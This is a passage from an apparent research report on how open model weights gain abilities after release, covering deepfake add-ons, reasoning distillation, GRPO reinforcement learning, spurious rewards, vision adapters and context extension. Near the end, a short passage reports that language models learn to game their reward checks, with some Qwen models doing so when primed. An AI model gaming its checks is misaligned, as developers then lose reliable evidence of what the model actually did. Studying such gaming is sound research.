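None of these figures measures capability. The major new abilities described here arrived within about nine months of release, and the hundreds of thousands of later add-ons mostly depict one more character, person or style. The best system anyone could build from the weights may have improved quickly for a year or so and slowly after that, but upload counts cannot show whether it did. A large collection can still be useful. *Stylus* introduced a program that automatically chooses suitable LoRAs for each prompt. The program outperformed plain Stable Diffusion even though 70%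 of the LoRAs available to it depicted characters and celebrities, which its test pictures did not feature.

### Models made to depict real people

The best-documented harm is deepfakes, realistic pictures of real people, usually made without their consent. Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, which users had downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Users uploaded almost 2,400 of these models in December 2024. Wagner and Cetinic, using a different label on the same site, counted 33,804 add-ons that imitate real people. The two counts must overlap heavily, so their sum would overstate the total.

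These totals cover every base model. Among variants that people had used, Hawkins and colleagues classed 810 of 10,991 Stable Diffusion variants (7%) as deepfake models, compared with 1,271 of 4,358 (29%) for Flux, a newer open family released in August 2024. Women were the subjects of 96% of these deepfake models. People also paid for such work. In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) examined 4,847 Civitai requests with rewards attached and found that 323 were for depictions of real people.

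Civitai later banned models of real people. Wagner and Cetinic cite reporting that about 5,000 of them then moved to Hugging Face.

### What carries over to language models

LoRA works much the same way in language models, and add-ons should accumulate there too, as the merging of Llama 2 derivatives suggests. Developers of language models also face the measurement problem that ControlNet exposed, because a test of how well a model answers written questions is weak evidence of what it could do once someone teaches it to accept pictures or operate a computer.

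The long life of Stable Diffusion 1.5 may be less typical. A LoRA or ControlNet made for it generally doesn't work with a newer model that has a different structure, so users who switch lose the add-ons they have collected. That probably kept many users on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Users of language models depend more on prompts and harnesses, which they can move to a better model with little work. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is also small enough to fine-tune on a good laptop, unlike the largest open language models.

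The biggest difference from language models is in what people added. If an image model can already draw faces, a handful of photographs gives it most of what it needs to reproduce a particular one. A language model couldn't learn to plan a difficult cyberattack from a handful of examples unless it could already do most of the planning. The history of Stable Diffusion 1.5 is therefore good evidence that people will find new uses for released weights, but weak evidence about how far later training can improve a language model's reasoning.

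## Training older models on stronger models' reasoning

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons at length before it answers. It also released six smaller models, made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on long written solutions from R1. The oldest of those existing models had been out for six months. The training improved their mathematics far more than imitating ChatGPT's answers had improved LLaMA's in 2023, and other groups soon got large gains by training on about a thousand examples.

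### How the training works

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Choose problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics or programming tasks with test cases.
2. Have a reasoning model, the teacher, write several full solutions to each problem, including its false starts and corrections.
3. Compare each final answer with the known one, or run the code, and discard the solutions that fail.
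4. Fine-tune the older model on the problems and the remaining solutions.

In the last step the older model learns to predict the teacher's solution one token at a time. For a problem *x* and a solution made up of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training reduces

loss = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

where *p* is the probability that the older model gives to the teacher's next token. Suppose the teacher wrote "Wait" after a doubtful step, and the older model gave that word a probability of 0.001. The word then adds 6.9 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.2, it adds only 1.6. After many such examples, the model is much more likely to stop and check its work in the places where the teacher would have.

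DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) includes one of the solutions used for training. The problem reduces to finding a positive whole number *n* for which √(*n*⁴ + 289) is also a whole number. The teacher model reached that expression, wrote that it seemed too simple, and rechecked its earlier steps. It later found *n* = 12 and confirmed that √(20,736 + 289) = 145 before answering.

Older models rarely work like this. On a set of 2024 competition problems, OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 711 tokens per problem and solved 24.7%, while R1 averaged 8,793 and solved 61.8%. Giving an older model more attempts helps only a little. On the 2024 AIME, taking GPT-4o's most common answer from 64 attempts raised its score from 9.3% to 13.4%. Each attempt starts afresh, so it cannot correct mistakes made in earlier ones.

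### DeepSeek's six distilled models

DeepSeek's training set had about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others, such as writing tasks and factual questions. The 800,000 examples averaged 5,355 tokens each, for a total of about 4.3 billion. Creating the set took 5,000 chip-hours, or $10,000 at $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek then fine-tuned each model for two or three passes through the data, with no reinforcement learning afterward.

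The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved after training. MATH-500 has competition math problems of mixed difficulty, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench has programming contest problems.

| Starting model | Released | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | September 2024 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
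| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | September 2024 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | September 2024 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | September 2024 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | December 2024 | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |

The closest available baseline for the 32B model is Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of the same base. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured that version at 26.7 on AIME, 84.0 on MATH-500 and 49.0 on GPQA Diamond. Distillation gave about 46 points more than Qwen's own training on AIME, the harder mathematics test, but only 13 more on GPQA Diamond, the science test. DeepSeek's data may explain part of the difference, since it had 395,000 mathematics examples and only about 10,000 in science and engineering.

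To test whether the 32B model needed a teacher model, DeepSeek also trained the same base with reinforcement learning alone for over 10,000 steps on mathematics, coding and science problems. Each step used 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, so the model learned from more than 5 million of its own attempts.

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
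| Reinforcement learning alone | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

The distilled model scored higher on every test, but the comparison leaves out the cost of training its teacher, R1, which DeepSeek produced by reinforcement learning on a model about twenty times larger. Because DeepSeek released R1's weights, others could use it as a teacher without paying for that training again. DeepSeek also expected reinforcement learning after distillation to raise the scores substantially, so this base model could probably score above 72.6.

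### How many examples it takes

Muennighoff and colleagues looked for the simplest method that would work. They collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a solution to each. They dropped the questions that ordinary Qwen models could answer and picked 1,000 from 50 subject areas, favoring those with long solutions.

Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. That is 7 chip-hours, or about $14, excluding the teacher's answers and the researchers' time. The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7 to 50.0.

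The team raised the score to 56.7 by changing how the model was run. Whenever the model tried to stop reasoning, the software added the word "Wait" so that it would continue. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so this gain amounts to two more correct answers. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) found that the method's apparent benefit from longer reasoning came largely from cutting reasoning short at the lower settings. Most of s1's improvement seems to come from the training.

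*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) got a similar result with 817 examples selected from tens of millions of problems. The solutions came from human experts and several models, including R1. Training on these examples raised the same model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, from 16.5 to 57.1 on AIME 2024. The starting score is ten points below the one in *s1* because *LIMO* averaged 16 attempts at each problem, whereas *s1* scored a single attempt. A developer that took its "before" score from one source and its "after" score from another could misjudge the gain by ten points.

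Both teams found that the choice of examples mattered a great deal. In *s1*, 1,000 examples picked at random gave an AIME score of only 36.7. Ye and colleagues sorted solutions to the same 500 problems into five quality levels, based on how well the steps were explained and checked. Training on the best solutions gave an AIME score about 15 points higher than training on the worst. Training on 100,000 conventional step-by-step solutions from another dataset lowered the score from 16.5 to 6.5. Worked solutions had greatly helped LLaMA 13B in 2023, but a much better base model apparently gained little from short ones.

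The starting model mattered even more. The same 817 examples brought Qwen1.5-32B, an older model of the same size pretrained on less mathematics, to only 10.0. Both teams concluded that the newer model already had the necessary knowledge and that the examples taught it to use that knowledge. Whether this holds for distillation in general depends on what pretraining limits, which is a separate dispute.

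Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, found more benefit from larger training sets. They ran over 1,000 controlled experiments on how to build a training set, most with 31,600 examples, then used the best choices to build a set of 1.2 million. Training on it raised the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on AIME 2025 from 8.0 to 53.3. Scaling s1's cost by model size and number of examples suggests that the final training run took very roughly 1,750 chip-hours, or $3,500, excluding the experiments and the generation of the teacher's answers.

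The team and its collaborators had already released three weaker versions, each of which used the reasoning data available at the time.

| Version | Training examples | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 17,000 | 12.7 | 31.8 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 114,000 | 25.3 | 44.1 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | About 1 million | 38.7 | 47.0 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million | 53.3 | 53.7 |

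The last version gained almost 15 points on AIME from a dataset only a fifth larger, so quality mattered here too. One improvement was using Alibaba's QwQ-32B as the teacher, because its answers made better training data than R1's, even though R1 scored higher on several of the tests. Another was having the teacher answer each question 16 times, which let the team enlarge the dataset without finding as many new questions.

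Guha and colleagues report that the final model scored 20.5 points higher than DeepSeek's distilled 7B model on GPQA Diamond, but that lead depends heavily on the test set-up. They measured DeepSeek's model at 33.2, while DeepSeek had reported 49.1, which would reduce the lead to under five points.

These findings conflict less than they first appear to, because a thousand good examples seem to get a strong 32B model about half of the available gain, and a larger set seems to get it much of the rest. Adding the other 58,000 examples raised s1's AIME score by one problem, but the test has so few problems that the uncertainty ranged from a 13-point loss to a 20-point gain. DeepSeek's distilled 32B model, trained on 800 times as many examples as s1, scored 72.6 against s1's 50.0. The teams used different teacher models and test settings, so the estimate of half is approximate.

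Checking the teacher's answers mattered less than the standard procedure implies. Only 53.6% of the solutions in s1's training set were correct. Guha and colleagues tried many ways of filtering out bad answers, and none clearly worked better than keeping them all. A student model can evidently learn how to work through a problem from a solution whose final answer is wrong.

### Teachers that arrive after the release

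When Meta released Llama 3.1 8B in July 2024, nobody had released a reasoning model like DeepSeek's R1. OpenAI's o1, which DeepSeek describes as the first, came out that September, and R1 followed in January 2025. Meta could have fine-tuned its model on every dataset available in July without producing the derivative that scored 50.4 on AIME 2024 six months later. GPT-4o, one of the best closed models when Llama 3.1 came out, scored 9.3 on the same test.

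A test before release therefore measures what people can do with the teachers available at the time, while the gain *G*(*T*, *B*) includes the effect of every teacher that appears within *T* years. Teachers have kept improving. R1 solved about 75% of the 2025 AIME problems, and gpt-oss-120b, released seven months later, solved 92.5% without tools. Students can come close to their teachers, at least in mathematics. DeepSeek's 32B model scored 72.6 on AIME 2024, compared with 79.8 for its teacher, R1. To forecast *G*, a developer has to forecast the best teacher available during the whole period. How much of the student's gain to credit to that teacher is a separate question.

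Before releasing a model, a developer can reduce the problem by distilling its own strongest model, even an unpublished one, into it and testing the result. If the student exceeds the threshold, the developer knows that distillation can take the model past it. If it doesn't, the result is only a lower bound on what later teachers could achieve. Trying several teachers would be sensible, since QwQ-32B's success shows that the highest-scoring model may not be the best teacher.

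The low cost of these gains also means that a small budget *B* gives little assurance that gains will be small. In the invented example of a margin, a $1,000 project gained 4 points in the first year. The s1 project gained 23 points on a real test about four months after Qwen2.5 came out, and its final training run cost about $14.

Mathematics is probably a favorable case, however, because it has many hard problems with known answers and recent models have been trained on a great deal of it. The results in science are smaller and less consistent. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 48.0 on GPQA Diamond. Training it on Ye and colleagues' mathematics examples raised its score to 66.7, but in the same tests, training it instead on the 114,000 examples from an earlier OpenThoughts dataset, which included science, lowered it to 42.9. A developer worried about biological weapons should not assume a 46-point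 gain, but it should still measure how reasoning data affects the dangerous skill itself, because training on mathematics alone can improve performance in other subjects.

### Hidden reasoning and terms of use

The companies that run the strongest closed models have tried to keep others from training on their outputs, for example by hiding the models' reasoning. OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, whereas QwQ, R1 and Gemini's early reasoning models showed the reasoning itself. Guha and colleagues credit that visibility with making this kind of distillation possible. A summary is probably much less useful for training, because it leaves out most of the checking and backtracking that the student model needs to learn.

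Hiding closed models' reasoning doesn't stop people from training older models on the reasoning of open-weight ones, though. Anyone who runs R1 or QwQ-32B can read every token it produces, and no company can later replace that reasoning with summaries. At worst, someone improving an old model has to wait until an open model reasons as well as the best closed models do now.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use also restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models. These terms are hard to enforce when customers conceal who they are. Lawfare reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all said in February 2026 that others had distilled their models without permission. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed them to Chinese labs.

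In April, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, took up the complaint, accusing mainly Chinese groups of industrial-scale distillation. He also said the resulting models did not match the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency went further and named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to MeriTalk, the agencies claimed that these companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development, as quoted in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of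 Frontier AI Models* (2026). They also said that the companies sent requests by several routes to gain unauthorized access and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams to share, and that the Chinese government probably knew (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*).

China replied the next day. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called on the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to its own technological strength. The commerce ministry called the allegations groundless but also defended distillation as a common, neutral technique that US companies use too. It threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

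The ministry is right that distillation is an ordinary technique, since DeepSeek used it on its own model's outputs and published the method. That doesn't address the narrower charge that the companies got access by deception. The alleged scale is at least technically plausible, because DeepSeek's distillation dataset had over 4 billion tokens. It is much harder to say how far the companies depended on American models.

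For a safety margin, the size of these campaigns matters more than who is right. A provider might notice 24,000 fraudulent accounts, but it is unlikely to notice someone who needs only 1,000 good solutions, which is no more than a busy customer might request in a day. Several of the accused companies publish their models' weights. If the accusation is correct, open models have already acquired some of the closed American models' abilities, and anyone can use those open models to teach an older one.

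## Reinforcement learning on released base models

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model learns from its own attempts at problems that a program can check, so unlike distillation, RLVR doesn't need a better model to copy. By March 2025, two months after DeepSeek published its RLVR run on Qwen2.5-32B, outside groups had matched the result and released their code. Some of the gains that these and other groups reported were large and real, but others came mostly from understating the starting model's score or from test problems that the model had probably seen in pretraining.

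### How GRPO works

The most common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to judge how well an answer is going. GRPO saves computing by dropping that network and comparing several answers to the same problem with one another. One round has four steps:

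1. The model writes a group of answers to a problem, often 8 or 16.
2. A program gives each answer a reward, such as 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The software works out each answer's advantage, which is (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. Training raises the probability of every token in the answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in those with a negative one.

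Suppose a model answers "What is 17 × 24?" four times, with 408, 398, 418 and 400. Only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The right answer's advantage is (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer's is (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. If two of the four had been right, the advantages would have been +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, so a rare success counts for more than a common one. If all four had been right or all four wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from these answers.

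GRPO also limits how far one round can move the model. For each token, let *ρ* be its new probability divided by its old one, and *A* the answer's advantage. Training maximizes the average of

min(*ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) × *A*)

where "clip" replaces any value outside the two bounds with the nearest bound. With *ε* = 0.2, training gains nothing by raising a good token's probability more than 20% in a round. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, points out that this limit is uneven. A token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while one at 90% can rise almost to 100%. The limit therefore favors whatever the model already tends to do.

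### What outside groups achieved

Most of the early projects, including the small-scale TinyZero, started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, released in September 2024. Three of the larger ones used the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that it scored 4.5 on AIME 2024 before reinforcement learning. The table compares these three projects' results with DeepSeek's and gives estimates of how many answers each model generated during training.

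| Project | Training problems | Answers written in training | AIME 2024 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 8,000 | 0.8 million per 100 rounds | 27.2 |
| DAPO | 17,000 | About 2.6 million, plus discarded groups | 50 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 129,000 | 9.8 million | 48.1 |
| DeepSeek | – | Over 5 million | 47.0 |

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used PPO rather than GRPO and reported needing only a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps. But each step used 8,192 answers, compared with DeepSeek's 512, so the model wrote about 1.6 times as many answers in total.

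Technique mattered as much as the amount of training. *DAPO* reports a score of only 30 on AIME 2024 with plain GRPO, and 50 after several changes, such as raising the upper limit on *ρ* and replacing groups in which every answer was right or every answer was wrong. The paper's code and data were also published, so the next team could start from the improved method.

In a smaller run, described in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 27 hours on eight A100 chips, which would cost about $430 at $2 per chip-hour. The base model scored 16.7 on AIME 2024 with the best prompt format they tried, and the trained model scored 43.3, a gain of eight problems out of 30. The run would cost about 30 times as much as s1's final training run, but it used no teacher model.

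Zeng and colleagues applied nearly the same recipe to ten base models, giving the weaker ones easier problems. The table shows scores before and after training for six of them.

| Base model | Released | School mathematics | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2023 | 21.2 → 75.0 | 4.2 → 15.8 | 0.0 → 0.2 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | February 2024 | 28.4 → 78.5 | 19.4 → 39.6 | 0.0 → 0.6 |
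| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 39.7 → 79.2 | 13.6 → 23.0 | 0.2 → 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 88.2 → 91.7 | 64.6 → 78.2 | 0.3 → 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | September 2024 | 92.9 → 95.9 | 68.6 → 82.4 | 4.5 → 27.2 |
| Mistral Small 24B | January 2025 | 78.6 → 92.0 | 43.6 → 70.6 | 0.5 → 13.1 |

The three oldest models improved a great deal on easy problems but hardly at all on AIME. Llama 3.1 8B stayed at 0.2 on AIME, although distillation from R1 had raised the same base model to 50.4. A developer that tried only reinforcement learning on this model would have badly underestimated how capable other people could make it.

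People can also apply reinforcement learning to a model that someone else has distilled. DeepScaleR, another 2025 project, started from DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model, and its developers announced that it surpassed OpenAI's o1-preview. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested DeepScaleR and similar models under uniform conditions and concluded that reinforcement learning on distilled models gave little or no statistically significant gain. This conclusion applies to the models as a group, so an individual model may still have improved. On a test as short as AIME, a model's score could vary by up to 15 points between runs that differed only in their random seed.

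The method has also worked on software repair. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, describes SWE-RL, which used GRPO to train a model to fix bugs and rewarded it based on how closely its fixes matched those programmers had made. The model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, which was then the best result for a medium-sized model. This reward takes little compute, but it may penalize a good fix that looks different from the programmer's.

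### Random rewards and weak baselines

An experiment with deliberately bad rewards raised the most serious doubts about these gains. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR's problems and varied what earned a reward. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| What earned a reward | Change on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
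| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a coin toss) | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | +13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss, which contain no information about mathematics, still produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models generally stayed about the same or got worse when trained with random rewards or rewards for wrong answers.

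Shao and colleagues traced much of the effect to the model's habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with random rewards raised the share with code above 90%. They propose that although random rewards raise token probabilities as often as they lower them, GRPO's limit on *ρ* biases the result toward what the model already does. Without the limit, the improvement no longer appeared reliably. Making the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points without any training.

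The starting score of 49.4% was also low for this model. Liu and colleagues tested the same weights on MATH-500 and got 0.0% with DeepSeek's prompt format, 50.6% with Qwen's own format and 69.0% with the bare question. From a 69.0% baseline, the model trained on coin-toss rewards gained about two points, and the model trained on correct answers gained between nine and ten instead of 29. These figures are rough because the two teams used different test settings, but changing the prompt alone could have produced most of the reported gain.

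Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most had understated the starting model's score. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained one did when tested properly.

Gains outside mathematics need the same careful interpretation. Zeng and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-32B at 62.7 on the knowledge test MMLU before reinforcement learning and at 82.5 afterward, but Hu and colleagues measured the same base model at 83.3. The 20-point gain therefore probably came from learning to answer in the expected format.

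There is also good evidence that Qwen2.5 had seen some of the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems. Llama 3.1 8B's figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On problems published in May 2025, Qwen's figures fell to 0.0% and 2.0%. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Alibaba's technical report on Qwen2.5-Math acknowledges possible contamination.

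Researchers still disagree about why random rewards work, and a review from October 2026, *Checking the Checkers*, considers the question open. Besides contamination and the limit on *ρ*, it discusses a third explanation, that strong models improve under random rewards whatever their family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports an experiment that used strings of random tokens as training problems and gave random rewards. For OLMo 2, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the results depended strongly on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a math problem.

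Some models have a good deal of unused ability that almost any training brings out, and this matters more to a developer than the cause. Training a model with random rewards before release could reveal part of that ability without an answer key. Better prompts might reveal much of the same ability with less compute. If they do, it should count toward *c*, the model's tested capability, rather than toward later growth.

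### What survives on newer tests

The 2025 AIME problems are a better test because they didn't exist when Qwen2.5 came out. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the rest for 20% of the 2024 problems but none of the 2025 ones. Most of the gain from bad rewards disappears on the 2025 problems. Shao and colleagues found that rewards other than the one for correct answers changed the 2025 score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, while rewarding correct answers still did clearly better.

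Open-Reasoner-Zero's 32B model scored 48.1 on AIME 2024 and 36.0 on AIME 2025. The base model scored only 4.5 on the 2024 problems, even though it may have seen some of them, so a gain of around 30 points seems to be real. Hochlehnert and colleagues describe this project as an exception, because the other models they tested after reinforcement learning dropped significantly on AIME 2025. Models fine-tuned on worked solutions dropped less. Open-Reasoner-Zero's 7B model scored 15.6 on the 2025 test, far below the 53.3 that OpenThinker3's 7B model reached through distillation.

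Wu and colleagues ruled out memorization by generating new arithmetic problems, some with many steps. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly ruined the model's arithmetic. So RLVR with correct rewards does improve performance on new problems, though whether it adds new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable is a separate dispute.

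### Where the method stops working

RLVR needs an automatic check, and many tasks don't have one. Hu and colleagues left out proofs and multiple-choice questions because their program couldn't grade them well, and *DAPO* rewrote problems so that every answer was a whole number. RLVR will probably raise cyber skills sooner than practical biology skills, because a computer can test code in seconds but a laboratory procedure has to be tested in a laboratory. Models can sometimes improve without an answer key. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 27.1 points on MATH-500 when rewarded for matching its own most common answers, though that gain is open to the same doubts as the others.

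Reinforcement learning also requires the model to succeed occasionally. If it solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance that a group of *n* answers contains at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts, that is 1.6% with 16 answers and 6.2% with 64. Sampling more answers therefore helps when successes are rare, but not when *p* is zero. When Zeng and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on hard problems, its answers grew longer without becoming more accurate, and training on easier problems worked better. Distillation can supply the first successes from another model, which is one reason to test it together with reinforcement learning.

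Ordinary instruction tuning can make later reinforcement learning less effective. Zeng and colleagues instruction-tuned copies of Mistral Small 24B for different numbers of steps before reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, the copy with no instruction tuning averaged 49.6 across six mathematics tests, and the copy with 4,000 steps averaged 34.0. A developer that publishes the base checkpoint as well as the instruction-tuned one may be giving other people a better starting point, and should test both.

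Finally, a model can learn to satisfy the check without doing the task. Weak models do this less, because a model can only learn to repeat a trick it has already produced by chance. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Llama 3.1 8B resisted gaming its reward even after researchers had primed it to do so, while Qwen models of similar size did not. Gaming wastes a training run, but anyone who notices it can fix the check and start again from the same released weights.

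## Adding vision, longer context and tools

Distillation and reinforcement learning mostly raise a model's scores on tests it could already attempt. People can also add abilities that a model entirely lacked at release, as ControlNet did for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Within months of LLaMA's leak, researchers had taught one of its derivatives to answer questions about pictures and had extended LLaMA's maximum input from about three pages to about fifty. Each addition took little more than a hundred chip-hours of training.

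### Connecting an image encoder

LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, joins two finished models. One is the image encoder from CLIP, which turns each patch of a picture into a list of numbers. The other is Vicuna, the chatbot derived from LLaMA. A language model also turns every token it receives into a list of numbers, so the only missing part is a translation from one kind of list to the other. LLaVA does this with a single matrix:

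*H* = *WZ*

*Z* is the encoder's output, *W* is the trained matrix (the projection), and *H* contains lists of numbers of the same length as those that represent words. The language model processes the patches as if they were words in the prompt.

Liu and colleagues first trained only *W*, on 595,000 captioned pictures, and left both models unchanged. They then trained *W* and the language model together on 158,000 questions and instructions about pictures. The two stages took at most 4 and 10 hours on eight A100 chips. The total was therefore at most 112 chip-hours, which would cost $224 at $2 per chip-hour.

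GPT-4 wrote the answers in the second training set without seeing any pictures, because the team used a text-only version. The team gave it captions and the coordinates of objects in each picture, and asked it to write as if it were looking at the picture. A teacher model can therefore produce useful training data for an ability it lacks.

GPT-4 marked LLaVA's answers to 90 questions about 30 photographs, along with reference answers that GPT-4 had written from descriptions of the photographs. LLaVA got 85.1% of the marks that the reference answers got, or 21.5% without the second stage of training. These figures probably overstate LLaVA's ability, since GPT-4 also wrote LLaVA's training data. On a more varied set of pictures, LLaVA got 67.3%, while BLIP-2, an earlier model that accepted pictures, got 38.1%.

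After further training on 12,726 school science questions from the ScienceQA dataset, LLaVA correctly answered 88.0% of the test questions that came with a picture. GPT-4 answered 70.8% of them correctly without the pictures, because some can be answered from the text alone. The 17-point gap is a better guide to how much vision adds than the 88.0% score, although LLaVA also had the advantage of training on similar questions.

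LLaVA recognized Elon Musk in photographs even though neither stage of its training included him. CLIP had probably learned to recognize him during its own pretraining, and the projection made that knowledge available to the language model. LLaVA also made basic mistakes, such as reporting strawberry-flavored yogurt in a fridge that contained strawberries and yogurt but no strawberry-flavored yogurt.

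### Stretching the context window

A model can only use text that fits in its context window, which for LLaMA was 2,048 tokens. That is too short for long documents or long reasoning, since the average solution in DeepSeek's distillation set was more than twice that length.

LLaMA represents word order with rotary position encoding. This method groups the numbers that represent a token into pairs and rotates each pair, like a clock hand, by an angle proportional to the token's position. In LLaMA 7B, the fastest pair completes a turn about every 6 tokens and the slowest about every 54,000. The model compares the rotated pairs of two tokens to calculate how much one matters to the other, so the result depends on how far apart the tokens are.

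Over 2,048 tokens, the slowest rotation in the model's position encoding covers only about 14 degrees. A longer text produces angles that never occurred in training, and the model breaks down. Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, measured LLaMA 7B's perplexity on books at 7.2 with 2,048 tokens and above 1,000 with 4,096. After 10,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning on longer texts, the model could still use only 2,560 tokens.

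Position interpolation squeezes the longer text into the range of positions that the model already knows:

new position = old position × *L*/*L*′

*L* is the old window and *L*′ is the new one. To extend the window from 2,048 tokens to 32,768, the software divides every position by 16. The 32,000th token gets position 2,000, and neighboring tokens are a sixteenth of a position apart. Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned the model for 1,000 steps to adjust it to the closer spacing.

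In one test, a five-digit number was hidden in a long stretch of repeated filler and the model was asked for it at the end. After only 200 training steps, LLaMA 7B could find the number anywhere in 32,768 tokens, although the test counted a success rate of 20% as enough. The closer spacing also lowered the model's score on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a short paragraph, from 76.1 to 64.7.

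Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023) reduced this damage with a method called *YaRN*. It keeps hands that made more than 32 turns in the original window at their original speed, because these fast hands help the model tell nearby tokens apart. It slows hands that made less than one turn by the full factor of 16, and slows the rest by an amount in between. For example, a hand that made ten turns keeps about a third of its speed. YaRN also multiplies the scores from comparing tokens by about 1.6, which makes the model concentrate more on the best matches.

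The table shows their results for LLaMA 7B with a window of 32,768 tokens. Perplexity is on mathematical texts, and lower is better.

| Method | Training steps | Perplexity using 2,048 tokens | Perplexity using 32,768 tokens | Knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 4.05 | – | 35.7 |
| Position interpolation | 0 | Over 100 | Over 100 | – |
| Position interpolation | 400 | 5.70 | 3.57 | 25.9 |
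| YaRN | 0 | 4.61 | 3.45 | – |
| YaRN | 400 | 4.19 | 2.77 | 30.0 |

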